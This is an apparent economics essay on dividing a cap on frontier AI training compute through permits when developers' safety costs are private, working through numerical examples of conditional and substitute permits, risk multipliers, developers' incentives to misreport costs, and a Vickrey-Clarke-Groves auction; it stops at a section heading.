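# Allocating training-compute permits when developers' safety costs are private information

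## Compute caps, permits and what the regulator does not know

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. A compute cap is a legal limit on that number, either for one developer or for all developers combined. A government that sets a joint cap must also divide it among developers. One way is to issue compute permits, each of which gives its holder the right to use one unit of training compute. Governments have long used similar permits for pollution, and economists have a large body of theory about how to allocate them. For frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, compute permits exist only in proposals.

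To divide the cap well, the government needs to know each developer's safety costs. Suppose it allows training only by developers that do certain safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. This work will cost some developers more than others, and to get the most out of a fixed amount of compute, the government would want to give more to those that can meet the requirement cheaply. But only the developers know their costs, and they have a reason to misstate them once the answer affects how much they may train. How should the government allocate permits, and does the best available method systematically disadvantage developers with high safety costs? Nobody appears to have published a solution to exactly this problem, but economists have solved closely related ones for regulated firms, auctions and pollution quotas. Applying those results to compute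 takes some care, and the first question is whether a government can ration compute at all.

### Counting operations

People in the industry also use "compute" to mean chips, whose speed is measured in floating-point operations per second. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

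In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph makes a good case that training compute is a practical quantity to regulate. Nobody can train a large model without it. A developer can estimate how much a run will use before it begins, and an outsider can check the amount afterwards. Frontier runs are so expensive that a rule aimed at them does not affect universities or small companies. Christoph also points out that much of the record-keeping already exists, because cloud providers track and bill the use of their processors by the hour.

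Compute also partly tracks what a regulator cares about, which is what a model can do and the harm it might cause. As developers add compute, along with data and model size, a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way testers score the answers. Either way, a count of operations gives only a rough estimate of a model's abilities, and its estimate of potential harm is less reliable still.

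Counts of training compute miss a good deal, partly because there is no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a large general dataset, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The count under the European Union's AI Act is wider and includes all compute used to enhance the model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A regulator would have to settle what to include before issuing permits, since each permit is a right to one unit of compute.

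Developers can also split their runs. If a rule applies only above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer might train a model in two stages of 6 × 10²⁴ each and describe them as separate projects. Christoph lists this kind of splitting among the problems his own scheme would face. Counting compute cumulatively helps only if the regulator can tell that both stages belong to the same model.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the new model much of the stronger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The AI Act's wording on synthetic data plausibly covers the compute used to generate those outputs. It is much less clear that the developer should also count the compute used to train the stronger model, and if that model belongs to a competitor, the developer may not know the figure.

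Training compute excludes inference, which is the running of a finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little compute, but the total across all users of a popular system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it work on a problem for longer, and a limit on training compute does not prevent this.

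Algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap more slowly than the other gaps do, but it may weaken it the most. Researchers have estimated that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. Three years of progress at that rate equals four doublings, so a fixed cap would by then allow models that once took sixteen times as much compute. The article therefore calls for any threshold to come with a procedure for updating it, and a cap would need one at least as much.

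A developer with better algorithms than its rival, or with a way to shift work from training to inference, gets more out of each permit. When the regulator allocates permits, it doesn't know each developer's safety costs, and it also cannot easily tell which developers have these advantages.

### A threshold is not a cap

Existing law uses training compute to trigger duties. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not cap compute, so a developer that meets these duties may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP or more.

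American attempts have been similar but less successful. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also contained a threshold, but the governor vetoed it. In the Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary site Congress Docket, and their developers would have to take part.

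A compute threshold does not limit total compute, so nobody has to decide how much each developer gets. That question arises only under a cap, and as of early December 2026 no government appears to have adopted one. The closest proposal before a legislature is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would then have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work. It gives no compute figure, but Landes puts the threshold for the pause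 at 10²⁵ operations in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

If that secondhand number is right, the bill caps the compute used to train any one model until the pause ends. No developer may exceed the cap, but each may train as many models as it likes below it, so there is no limited quantity of compute to divide among them.

The bill is unlikely to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in what was then a Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it is still in committee. The November elections helped, but they left Democrats without enough seats to override a presidential veto on their own, and Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democratic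 seats in the next House and at least 56 in the Senate, while an override takes 290 and 67 votes.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation on 30 November that would limit the speed of AI development rather than the quantity of compute. It includes risk assessments before training and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

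On the same day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed safety cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models and warned that the costs could fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. Sacks was talking about a threshold, but a permit system with a safety requirement faces the same complaint, that one rule burdens some developers more than others.

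### Two designs for permits

Christoph models his proposal, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, on the EU's carbon market. Since 2005 the EU has capped total emissions from participating polluters and let them trade permits. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but by his figures emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%.

An AI regulator would first define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs over a given period and require developers to hold permits for what they use. A risk multiplier, based on independent evaluations of each developer's safeguards, would adjust the number of permits required, so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same run. Developers could trade permits.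 The regulator would audit at random and impose escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. Auctioning permits would also raise money, which Christoph would like to spend partly on audit capacity in countries that lack it.

Christoph expects trade to move scarce compute to its most valuable uses and to uncover the cheapest ways to comply. If so, the regulator does not need to know anyone's costs, because trading will reveal them. This standard argument for tradable permits has considerable merit, but he does not consider the case of a developer that profits from hiding its safety costs.

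The other design appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, which earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As part of the deal, participating countries let their total production of compute and robots grow by at most a factor of four a year, and companies buy tradable permits at auction. By 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a yardstick), and demand is so strong that permits have become the expensive constraint.

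These permits limit the total amount of compute rather than training runs. A company with a permit for a chip could use the chip to train a model or to serve customers. The permit does not depend on the company's safety work, so safety costs affect the allocation only through what the company is willing to bid. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders released a bill in March 2026 for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would also restrict the supply of compute. Permits can also serve other purposes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) counts state-issued compute and robot permits among the policies for spreading the gains from AI more widely. Christoph's version fits the problem of safety costs better than these approaches because it caps training itself and ties the permits to safeguards.

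### Asking a developer what safety costs

In a hypothetical example, two developers each value *q* units of training compute at 10*q* − *q*²/2. One more unit is then worth 10 − *q*, so the first is worth nearly 10 and each further unit a little less. The developers differ only in their safety cost, *c*, which is the cost of meeting the safety requirement for one unit of training compute. It is 2 for the low-cost developer and 4 for the high-cost developer. The government caps their joint compute at 10 units to address any harm that training might do to other people, which these numbers leave out.

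Without a cap, each developer would train until one more unit was worth no more than its safety cost. The low-cost developer would use 8 units and the high-cost one 6, or 14 in all, so the cap binds. A regulator that knew both costs would maximise total net value under the cap by dividing the 10 units so that the last one was worth the same to each developer after safety costs. Setting 8 − *q* for the low-cost developer equal to 6 − *q* for the high-cost developer gives the efficient allocation, which is 6 units and 4 respectively. Each developer's net value is 10*q* − *q*²/2 − *cq*, before any payment for permits.

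| | Low-cost developer: units | Low-cost developer: net value | High-cost developer: units | High-cost developer: net value | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 8 | 32 | 6 | 18 | 50 |
| Efficient allocation | 6 | 30 | 4 | 16 | 46 |
| Equal split | 5 | 27.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 45 |

Now suppose the regulator does not know *c*. We generously assume it still knows how much the developers value compute, but each developer's safety cost is private information, which the developer knows and the regulator does not. The regulator could ask both developers for their safety cost per unit and promise to hand out the permits for free, in whatever way would be efficient if the answers were true. A rule like this, which turns developers' reports or bids into permits and payments, is called a mechanism. Under this one, each developer gets 5 units of compute, plus half the amount by which its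 rival's reported cost exceeds its own, or minus half the amount by which its rival's reported cost is below its own.

Suppose the low-cost developer answers truthfully. If the high-cost developer does too, it gets 4 permits and a net value of 16. If it reports a safety cost of 2, it gets 5 permits and a net value of 17.5. If it reports zero, it gets 6 permits and a net value of 18, the same as it would have had with no cap. The low-cost developer also gains by reporting zero when its rival is honest, going from 6 permits to 7 and from a net value of 30 to 31.5. If both report zero, each receives 5 permits and the regulator learns nothing from its letters.

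If the regulator also reimburses safety work at whatever cost the developer reported, the incentive to lie reverses, and a low-cost developer now gains by exaggerating its cost. Against an honest rival, it ends up with 42 if it reports its true cost of 2, and with 47.5 if it reports 4.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if no developer gains by misreporting its cost. Neither of these mechanisms is, but the regulator can easily create one that is by ignoring the reports and giving each developer 5 permits. In the example, this reduces total net value from 46 to 45, and the loss would grow if the developers' costs were further apart. It is harder to design a mechanism that gets honest reports and also uses them to allocate permits.

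The efficient allocation gives the high-cost developer 4 permits and the low-cost developer 6, so the high-cost developer gets one fewer than under an equal split. Compared with having no cap, each developer loses 2 units, which is a quarter of the low-cost developer's compute and a third of the high-cost developer's. A fully informed, unbiased regulator would still choose this allocation, because the low-cost developer gets more value, after safety costs, from the unit that would be the high-cost developer's fifth. One can call this disadvantage unfair, particularly if the developer's costs are high through no fault of its own, but it does not result from the regulator's lack of information.

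Comparing an outcome with that fully informed choice isolates the effect of the regulator's ignorance. One question is whether this ignorance, or whatever the regulator does to get around it, reduces the high-cost developer's allocation below 4 permits. Another is whether that developer earns less profit than it would have if the regulator had known its cost from the start. The answers can differ because profit also depends on what the developers pay for their permits, and in the table they pay nothing.

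## What a safety cost is, and whether a permit requires safety work or replaces it

The analysis so far has not depended on why the two developers in the example have safety costs of 2 and 4 per unit of compute, but a regulator would want to know. A developer's costs may be high because it is bad at safety work or because it does more than the law requires, and it would be odd to respond to both cases in the same way.

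The regulator also has to decide whether a permit requires safety work or replaces it. If a developer needs both a permit and the safety work before it can train, a high safety cost makes permits less valuable to it. If a permit lets the developer skip the safety work, a high safety cost makes permits more valuable, and the high-cost developer ends up with more of them.

### What goes into the cost

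Researchers often call the extra cost of making an AI system safe a "safety tax" or an "alignment tax", where alignment means trying to get a system to do what its developers intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost includes developers' time, extra compute and worse performance as well as money.

Evaluations are probably the easiest part to price. A developer has to test its model for dangerous abilities, and a regulator will want an outsider to check the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives very uncertain estimates for four levels of outside scrutiny. The lightest would take a few weeks to a few months and cost about $300,000 to $600,000. The next would cost $1 million or more, and the top two, which involve continuous access to the developer's systems, could cost several million a year.

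The cost of security is harder to estimate. Guarding a model against theft takes staff and equipment, and it also slows down researchers who can no longer open the model's files whenever they like. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it, have a similar hidden cost if the model also starts refusing harmless requests.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, the tax is 100%. He counts delay separately, because each day of safety work costs the developer what customers would have paid to use the unsafe model. OpenAI spent about nine months on alignment work for GPT-3, but about three on later models because it could reuse data and code. Leike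 wrote this when ChatGPT was new, so his categories are more useful now than his figures.

Much of this work uses compute that the developer could have used for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. To double the safety share, the laboratory must take a ninth of the compute serving customers or a tenth of the compute in capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays every later model, and also delays the point when the laboratory can switch its research compute to serving customers. Which loss is smaller depends mostly on how much of that research compute customers could then use. Safety research is broader than complying with a permit, but the same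 accounting applies. Two developers doing identical safety work can face different costs because they give up different things.

Safety work may also use up permits. Developers do much of their safety training during fine-tuning, and if a permit scheme counted that compute, as the AI Act does, the price of permits would become part of the safety cost. The regulator could exempt safety training, but Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and an exemption would give developers a reason to make the two even harder to distinguish.

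### Which costs grow with compute

The example treats safety cost as a flat amount per unit of compute. Real costs behave less conveniently.

| Part of the cost | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and audits | Number of models, and how closely someone checks them |
| Security | How dangerous the model is if stolen |
| Safeguards | A development cost per model, then how much people use it |
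| Delay | Revenue the developer could be earning |
| Lost performance | How much people use the model |

Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed about the same effort. A fixed cost like this is a tenth as large per unit of compute for a developer with ten times the compute.

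Other safety costs jump when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" in developers' own safety policies, which call for further precautions at such thresholds. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires security controls and safeguards once a model reaches its "High" level for biological and chemical capabilities. A little more compute could push a model over a threshold and make the whole run more expensive to safeguard.

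*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives a model that helps show when a flat cost per unit is reasonable. A developer splits its compute between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. Performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, where *B* measures how well the developer turns compute into performance. Safety, defined as the probability of not causing a disaster, is *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^−θ, where *A* measures how good the developer is at safety work and θ measures how much harder models are to make safe as their performance rises.

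Suppose a regulator requires some fixed level of *s*. Rearranging the two equations gives the safety compute the developer needs:

*X*ₛ = (*sB*^θ / *A*)^(1/α) × *X*ₚ^(βθ/α)

If θ is zero, more capable models are no harder to make safe, and the developer needs the same safety compute whatever it trains. If βθ/α equals 1, safety compute grows in proportion to performance compute, which gives the flat cost in the example. If it is above 1, each further unit of performance compute requires more safety compute than the last. Nobody knows which case applies to frontier models. Jensen and colleagues assumed these curves partly because some safety benchmarks follow them, and they acknowledged that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance scales.

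The relevant cost for dividing permits is that of making one more unit safe. An audit bill that is the same for 4 units as for 5 does not affect the fifth permit's value to a developer, though it can still make the developer give up training altogether.

### Four reasons for a high cost

Suppose a regulator learns that one developer's safety cost is 4 and its rival's is 2. The efficient allocation seems to require giving 4 permits to the first developer and 6 to its rival, but whether the regulator should do so depends on why their costs differ.

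The developer may have worse safety technology, which means a lower *A* in the model of Jensen and colleagues. Suppose its rival has software that finds dangerous behaviour automatically, while the developer has to pay people to look. The developer really does use more resources to make a unit of compute safe, so for now it should get only 4 permits. But the software already exists, and copying it costs almost nothing. If the rival shared it, both developers would have a cost of 2 and get 5 permits each, and total net value would rise from 46 to 55. Choosing the efficient split over an equal one added only 1. A regulator facing this kind of cost difference should therefore focus more on spreading the technology than on dividing permits.

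The rival would not share for free, because its own net value would fall from 30 to 27.5. The high-cost developer would gain 11.5, though, so it could pay a licence fee that leaves both better off. (A developer may also report a low cost because it wrongly believes safety is easy, which is a different and more dangerous problem.)

A high average safety cost that comes from small scale calls for a different response. Suppose making another unit safe costs each developer 2, but the smaller one also has a fixed audit bill of 8. Spread over 4 units, the bill adds 2 per unit and brings the smaller developer's average cost to 4. A regulator that allocated permits by average cost would give it 4 permits and its rival 6. But either developer's fifth unit costs only 2 to make safe, so the efficient split is 5 each, provided the smaller developer goes on training. Using the average would also make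 the problem worse over time, because with fewer permits the smaller developer would have fewer units to spread the bill over. Its average cost would rise, which would appear to justify giving it even fewer permits.

A third developer may have high costs because its product is riskier. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. This makes the same safety requirement much harder to meet, and some requirements may be impossible to meet. The cost is real and the regulator should count all of it, but compensating the developer for it would mean paying the developer to choose the riskier product. Open weights also have benefits, such as those to outside researchers, which the developer may not include when it values compute. If so, the regulator should add them to the value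 of the training without changing the safety cost.

Good algorithms can have a similar effect. A developer with a high *B* gets a more capable model from each unit of compute. If more capable models are harder to make safe, each unit also costs more to safeguard, so the developer's high safety cost partly reflects its skill at building AI.

Finally, a developer may choose a stricter standard than the law requires. Suppose both developers can meet the legal requirement for 2 per unit, and one spends another 2 per unit on extra precautions. Its safety cost in the sense used here is still 2, because the requirement doesn't include the extra work. But if it is committed to that work, it will value each permit as if its safety cost were 4, and in a market it will buy only 4 permits while its rival buys 6. The more careful developer therefore trains less, and it is not rewarded in the market for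 the harm it prevents.

If the extra precautions prevent at least 2 of harm to other people per unit, the efficient allocation gives this developer at least as many permits as its rival. A credit equal to the harm prevented would produce that allocation. Without the credit, competition tends to favor the developer that takes fewer precautions. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, where customers can switch easily. He observed that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with more safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which spread more widely, though he noted that the products differed in other ways too.

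The regulator would have to check that the precautions were real and that the developer maintained them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy for when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", which could be much lower than the standard it had previously set itself.

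A regulator therefore should not treat these developers alike. But it knows neither the amounts nor the causes of their costs, so they could all plausibly report a cost of 4, and each has a reason to claim the most sympathetic explanation for it.

### Permits that require safety work

A conditional permit allows a developer to train only if the developer also does the required safety work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes something close to this. Only developers that submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems, and Belfield would also consider making access to the newest AI chips depend on taking part. His proposal does not divide a fixed amount of compute among developers, but a regulator that capped compute could attach the same condition to each unit.

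The running example uses conditional permits, which a developer can use only after paying for the safety work. Another permit is worth 10 − *q* − *c* to a developer that already has *q* permits and has safety cost *c*, so a higher safety cost reduces what it would pay. With 4 permits each, the low-cost developer would pay up to 4 for another and the high-cost developer up to 2. If the regulator sold the 10 permits at a single price and both developers took that price as given, the price would be 2, and the low-cost developer would buy 6 permits and the high-cost developer 4.

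### Permits that replace safety work

A pollution permit, by contrast, is a substitute for cleaning up, because a factory can either cut its emissions or hold permits to cover them. A substitute permit for compute would let a developer train without safeguards. Developers could then train as much as they liked, as long as they safeguarded all the compute that they did not cover with permits.

Suppose each of the two developers plans to train 10 units whatever happens, and the government allows only 8 unsafeguarded units between them. They must safeguard the other 12. Safeguarding *a* units costs a developer *ca*²/2, so safeguarding a little more costs *ca* per unit. This marginal cost rises as the developer runs out of easy cases. The values of *c* are still 2 and 4, but *c* now determines how fast the marginal cost rises.

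Safeguarding 12 units costs least when the last unit safeguarded costs the same at both developers. The last of *a* units costs 2*a* at the low-cost developer and 4*a* at the high-cost one, so the low-cost developer safeguards 8 units and the high-cost developer safeguards 4. The low-cost developer then needs 2 permits to cover the rest of its training, and the high-cost developer needs 6. At this division, a permit saves either developer 16 in safeguarding costs, so the market price is 16.

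| | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units trained | 10 | 10 |
| Units safeguarded | 8 | 4 |
| Permits held | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of safeguarding | 64 | 32 |
| Cost of permits at 16 each | 32 | 96 |
| Total cost | 96 | 128 |

A developer's share of the permits is a poor guide to whether the scheme has treated it well. The high-cost developer has three times as many permits as its rival but is still worse off, because it pays 128 to train its 10 units while the low-cost developer pays 96. Giving the permits away equally would help both, but the high-cost developer would still pay more. With 4 free permits each and no trading, the low-cost developer would pay 36 for safeguards and the high-cost developer would pay 72. If the low-cost developer then sold its rival 2 permits at 16 each, their net costs would fall to 32 and 64.

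Field and Olewiler's *Compliance Costs, Uncertainty, and Information* gives a textbook example from environmental economics in which two polluters share 84 permits and the one with high clean-up costs ends up with 59. Part of the gap reflects size, since without regulation the high-cost polluter would have emitted 80 tonnes and the other 60. But its permits also cover a larger share of its original emissions, 74% compared with 42% for the low-cost polluter. Of the policies compared, auctioned permits and an equivalent tax leave the high-cost polluter worst off, even though it gets most of the permits in the auction.

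With conditional permits, developers with high safety costs get fewer permits. Proposals for compute permits often cite carbon markets, so a reader could easily apply the carbon-market result directly to compute and wrongly conclude that a permit market favours these developers.

I also doubt that substitute permits suit the most serious AI risks.

Field and Olewiler assume that a tonne of pollution does the same harm whichever firm emits it, so only the total matters. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide but less so for frontier models, because a single unsafeguarded model could do most of the damage the scheme is meant to prevent, and careful work on other models would not offset it. Permits that replace safety work make more sense for small harms that add up across many models.

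### Which way developers would misreport

With conditional permits, a developer that wants more free permits should understate its safety cost, as both developers did in the example by reporting zero. With substitute permits, it should exaggerate that cost. Suppose the regulator gives away 8 substitute permits so as to minimize the developers' total safeguarding bill, assuming their reports are true. If the high-cost developer reports a cost of 10 instead of 4 and its rival is honest, it gets all 8 permits, and its safeguarding bill falls from 32 to 8. If only the low-cost developer lies, reporting a cost of 4, it gets 4 permits instead of 2, and its bill falls from 64 to 36.

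Economists studying pollution have long known about this problem. In *Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Tax with Asymmetric Information*, Caffera and Stranlund summarise a 1977 paper by Evan Kwerel on a regulator that sets policy using firms' reports of their clean-up costs. If the regulator used only pollution licences, firms had an unlimited incentive to exaggerate these costs, because it would allow more pollution when reported costs were high. Firms had an unlimited incentive to understate their costs if the regulator used only an emissions charge, because lower reported costs would lead it to set a lower charge.

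Firms might exaggerate their costs even if they did not know how the regulator would use their answers. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, thought this more likely than honesty. A developer that exaggerated its safety costs under a conditional scheme would receive fewer permits.

Under conditional permits, developers still have a reason to exaggerate their safety costs at an earlier stage, when the regulator is deciding how much safety work to require. Field and Olewiler describe how a polluter facing an emissions standard claims high costs in the hope of a more lenient one. A developer could do the same while the safety requirement is being negotiated, then claim low costs once the regulator starts allocating permits. The regulator should at least keep a record of the developer's earlier claim to compare with the later one.

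### A risk multiplier does some of both

Under the risk multiplier that Christoph proposes, a developer can either do safety work or hold extra permits. Safety work is therefore not compulsory, but a permit does not fully replace it.

He gives no figures for the multiplier, but the running example can illustrate its effect. Suppose that, as in the original example, there are 10 permits, the developers value compute the same way, and safeguarding a unit costs 2 or 4. A safeguarded unit needs one permit, while an unsafeguarded unit has no safety cost but needs two.

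A developer will do the safety work if it costs less than the extra permit. At a permit price between 2 and 4, only the low-cost developer does the work. For each unit of training, it pays its safety cost of 2 plus the price of one permit, while the high-cost developer pays for two permits. Their combined demand equals 10 permits at a price of 3.6. The low-cost developer trains 4.4 units with 4.4 permits, and the high-cost developer trains 2.8 units with 5.6 permits.

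So the high-cost developer has more permits and trains less. It looks favoured if we count permits and disadvantaged if we count compute. The result depends on the size of the multiplier:

| Permits needed per unsafeguarded unit | Permit price | Low-cost developer: units trained | Low-cost developer: permits | High-cost developer: units trained | High-cost developer: permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
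| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| More than 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

If an unsafeguarded unit needs only one permit, neither developer has a reason to do safety work, and they split the compute equally. If it needs more than three, both do the work, and the outcome is the same as with conditional permits. A regulator using Christoph's scheme can therefore get quite different results for high-cost developers by changing how many permits an unsafeguarded unit needs.

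The multiplier also means that the cap limits compute weighted by risk, so total training compute can go up or down. In the middle row, 10 permits allow only 7.2 units of training. If very good safeguards reduced the requirement to half a permit per unit, the same 10 permits could cover 20 units. That is sensible if good safeguards remove most of the danger. If the government also fears what a well-guarded but very capable model might do, it should not let the requirement fall below one permit per unit.

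A regulator could instead reward safety when it hands out free permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discusses this kind of adjustment for a scheme meant to make AI more energy-efficient and accessible to smaller companies. Existing carbon markets often base free permits on a company's past emissions or on an efficiency benchmark. Under a benchmark, the regulator can also scale a company's allocation up or down, for example to penalise dirty energy. Scaling free permits by a developer's past safety record would make safe developers richer, but every further unit of training would still need one permit, whether or not it was safeguarded. This would encourage safety work only if the developer expected a better allocation next time, whereas Christoph's multiplier rewards the work on each run.

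Christoph's scheme also spares the regulator from asking what safety costs, because independent evaluators judge the safeguards themselves. But it gives developers a reason to make their safeguards look better than they are. At a permit price of 3.6, a false pass would save the high-cost developer 3.6 per unit, because it would not need the second permit, and the low-cost developer 2, because it could skip the safety work. Christoph accepts this risk and compares his scheme to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets and face the same problem. But a bank regulator can eventually see which loans went bad, while an AI regulator may have very few failures to learn from.

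## How an auction can allocate permits efficiently when costs are private

From here on, all permits are conditional. When the regulator asked for safety costs and gave permits away based on the answers, both developers had a reason to report zero. An auction can do better because a developer that overstates how much it wants permits has to pay for them.

### What the efficient allocation rewards

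At a price of *p* per permit, the low-cost developer wants 8 − *p* permits and the high-cost developer wants 6 − *p*. Their combined demand is 10 when the price is 2. At that price, the low-cost developer buys 6 permits and the high-cost developer buys 4, which is the efficient allocation. The price also measures how tight the cap is, because raising the cap slightly would add net value at a rate of 2 per unit.

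The developers' safety costs matter here only because they reduce what a permit is worth. Suppose the high-cost developer has better algorithms and values *q* units at 13*q* − *q*²/2. After safety costs, its next unit is now worth 9 − *q*, compared with 8 − *q* for its rival. The efficient allocation therefore gives it 5.5 permits and its rival 4.5, even though its safety cost is twice as high.

An auction also removes the need to assume, as we did earlier, that the regulator knows how much developers value compute, because a bid already combines value and cost. The regulator can't tell from a low bid whether the developer's safety work is expensive or its model is unpromising, but it doesn't need to know which. It still has to add anything developers leave out of their bids, such as the harm that a careful developer's extra precautions prevent.

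### Why honest reports cannot earn a high-cost developer more permits

If the developers value compute equally, no mechanism that relies on honest reports can give more permits to the developer with the higher cost, even to make up for its disadvantage.

Suppose a developer's cost is either 2 or 4, and only the developer knows which. Let *Q*(*r*) be the number of permits it expects to get if it reports a cost of *r*, given what its rivals might report. Let *B*(*r*) be the value it expects from training with those permits, minus what it expects to pay for them. If its true cost is *c*, its expected profit is *B*(*r*) − *cQ*(*r*). Honesty has to be at least as profitable as lying for both possible costs:

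*B*(2) − 2*Q*(2) ≥ *B*(4) − 2*Q*(4)

*B*(4) − 4*Q*(4) ≥ *B*(2) − 4*Q*(2)

Adding the two lines cancels every *B* and leaves *Q*(2) ≥ *Q*(4). A developer with a cost of 4 therefore never expects more permits than it would with a cost of 2. Because the payments have dropped out, this result holds whatever the regulator charges or hands back. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses the same step to study a buyer and a seller.

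To turn this into a comparison between two developers, we must assume that the mechanism treats them alike and that each faces the same odds about its rival's cost. Without equal treatment, the regulator could favour one company by name. The result also allows a tie, which happens if the regulator ignores the reports and gives each developer 5 permits.

Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar condition for pollution that applies even if the regulator has a goal other than efficiency. Taxes can induce honest reports and achieve the regulator's goal only if a firm's target level of pollution does not rise as its marginal cost of polluting rises. A compute regulator that wanted to help high-cost developers by giving them extra permits would need evidence of their costs beyond their own reports. It could more easily help them with money, as long as the amount did not depend on their reports.

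### Paying for the loss to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule gets honest reports by charging each developer for the loss it causes the others. Each developer reports how much it values every possible quantity of permits after safety costs. The regulator then chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. To set a developer's payment, the regulator calculates the total reported value the others would have had if that developer had not taken part, then subtracts the total they have in the chosen allocation.

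In the example, the high-cost developer alone would train 6 units and have a net value of 18. With its rival present, it trains 4 units and has a net value of 16, so the low-cost developer pays the difference of 2. The low-cost developer alone would train 8 units and have a net value of 32. With its rival present, it trains 6 units and has a net value of 30, so the high-cost developer also pays 2. After these payments, the low-cost developer's profit is 28 and the high-cost developer's is 14.

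Neither developer can gain by misreporting its cost. If the high-cost developer reports a cost of 2, it gets a fifth permit, and its net value rises from 16 to 17.5. But it must pay the 4.5 that its rival now loses because of its participation, so its profit falls to 13. If it reports a cost of zero, it gets six permits, pays 8 and makes a profit of 10. If the low-cost developer reports a cost of 4, it gets one fewer permit and its profit falls from 28 to 27.

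The rule works because a developer's profit equals the total net value of all developers minus an amount that its own report cannot change. The developer therefore wants the regulator to choose the allocation with the highest true total, which it achieves by reporting truthfully. Economists call truthful reporting a dominant strategy here because it is best whatever rivals report. This is useful for a new regulator because developers do not have to guess what their rivals will do.

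The payments are small because either developer alone would leave some of the cap unused. The low-cost developer would use only 8 permits, so the first 2 permits its rival gets take nothing away from it. Both developers pay the same total, but the high-cost developer gets fewer permits, so it pays more for each one, 0.5 compared with about 0.33.

### Three ways to pay for the same allocation

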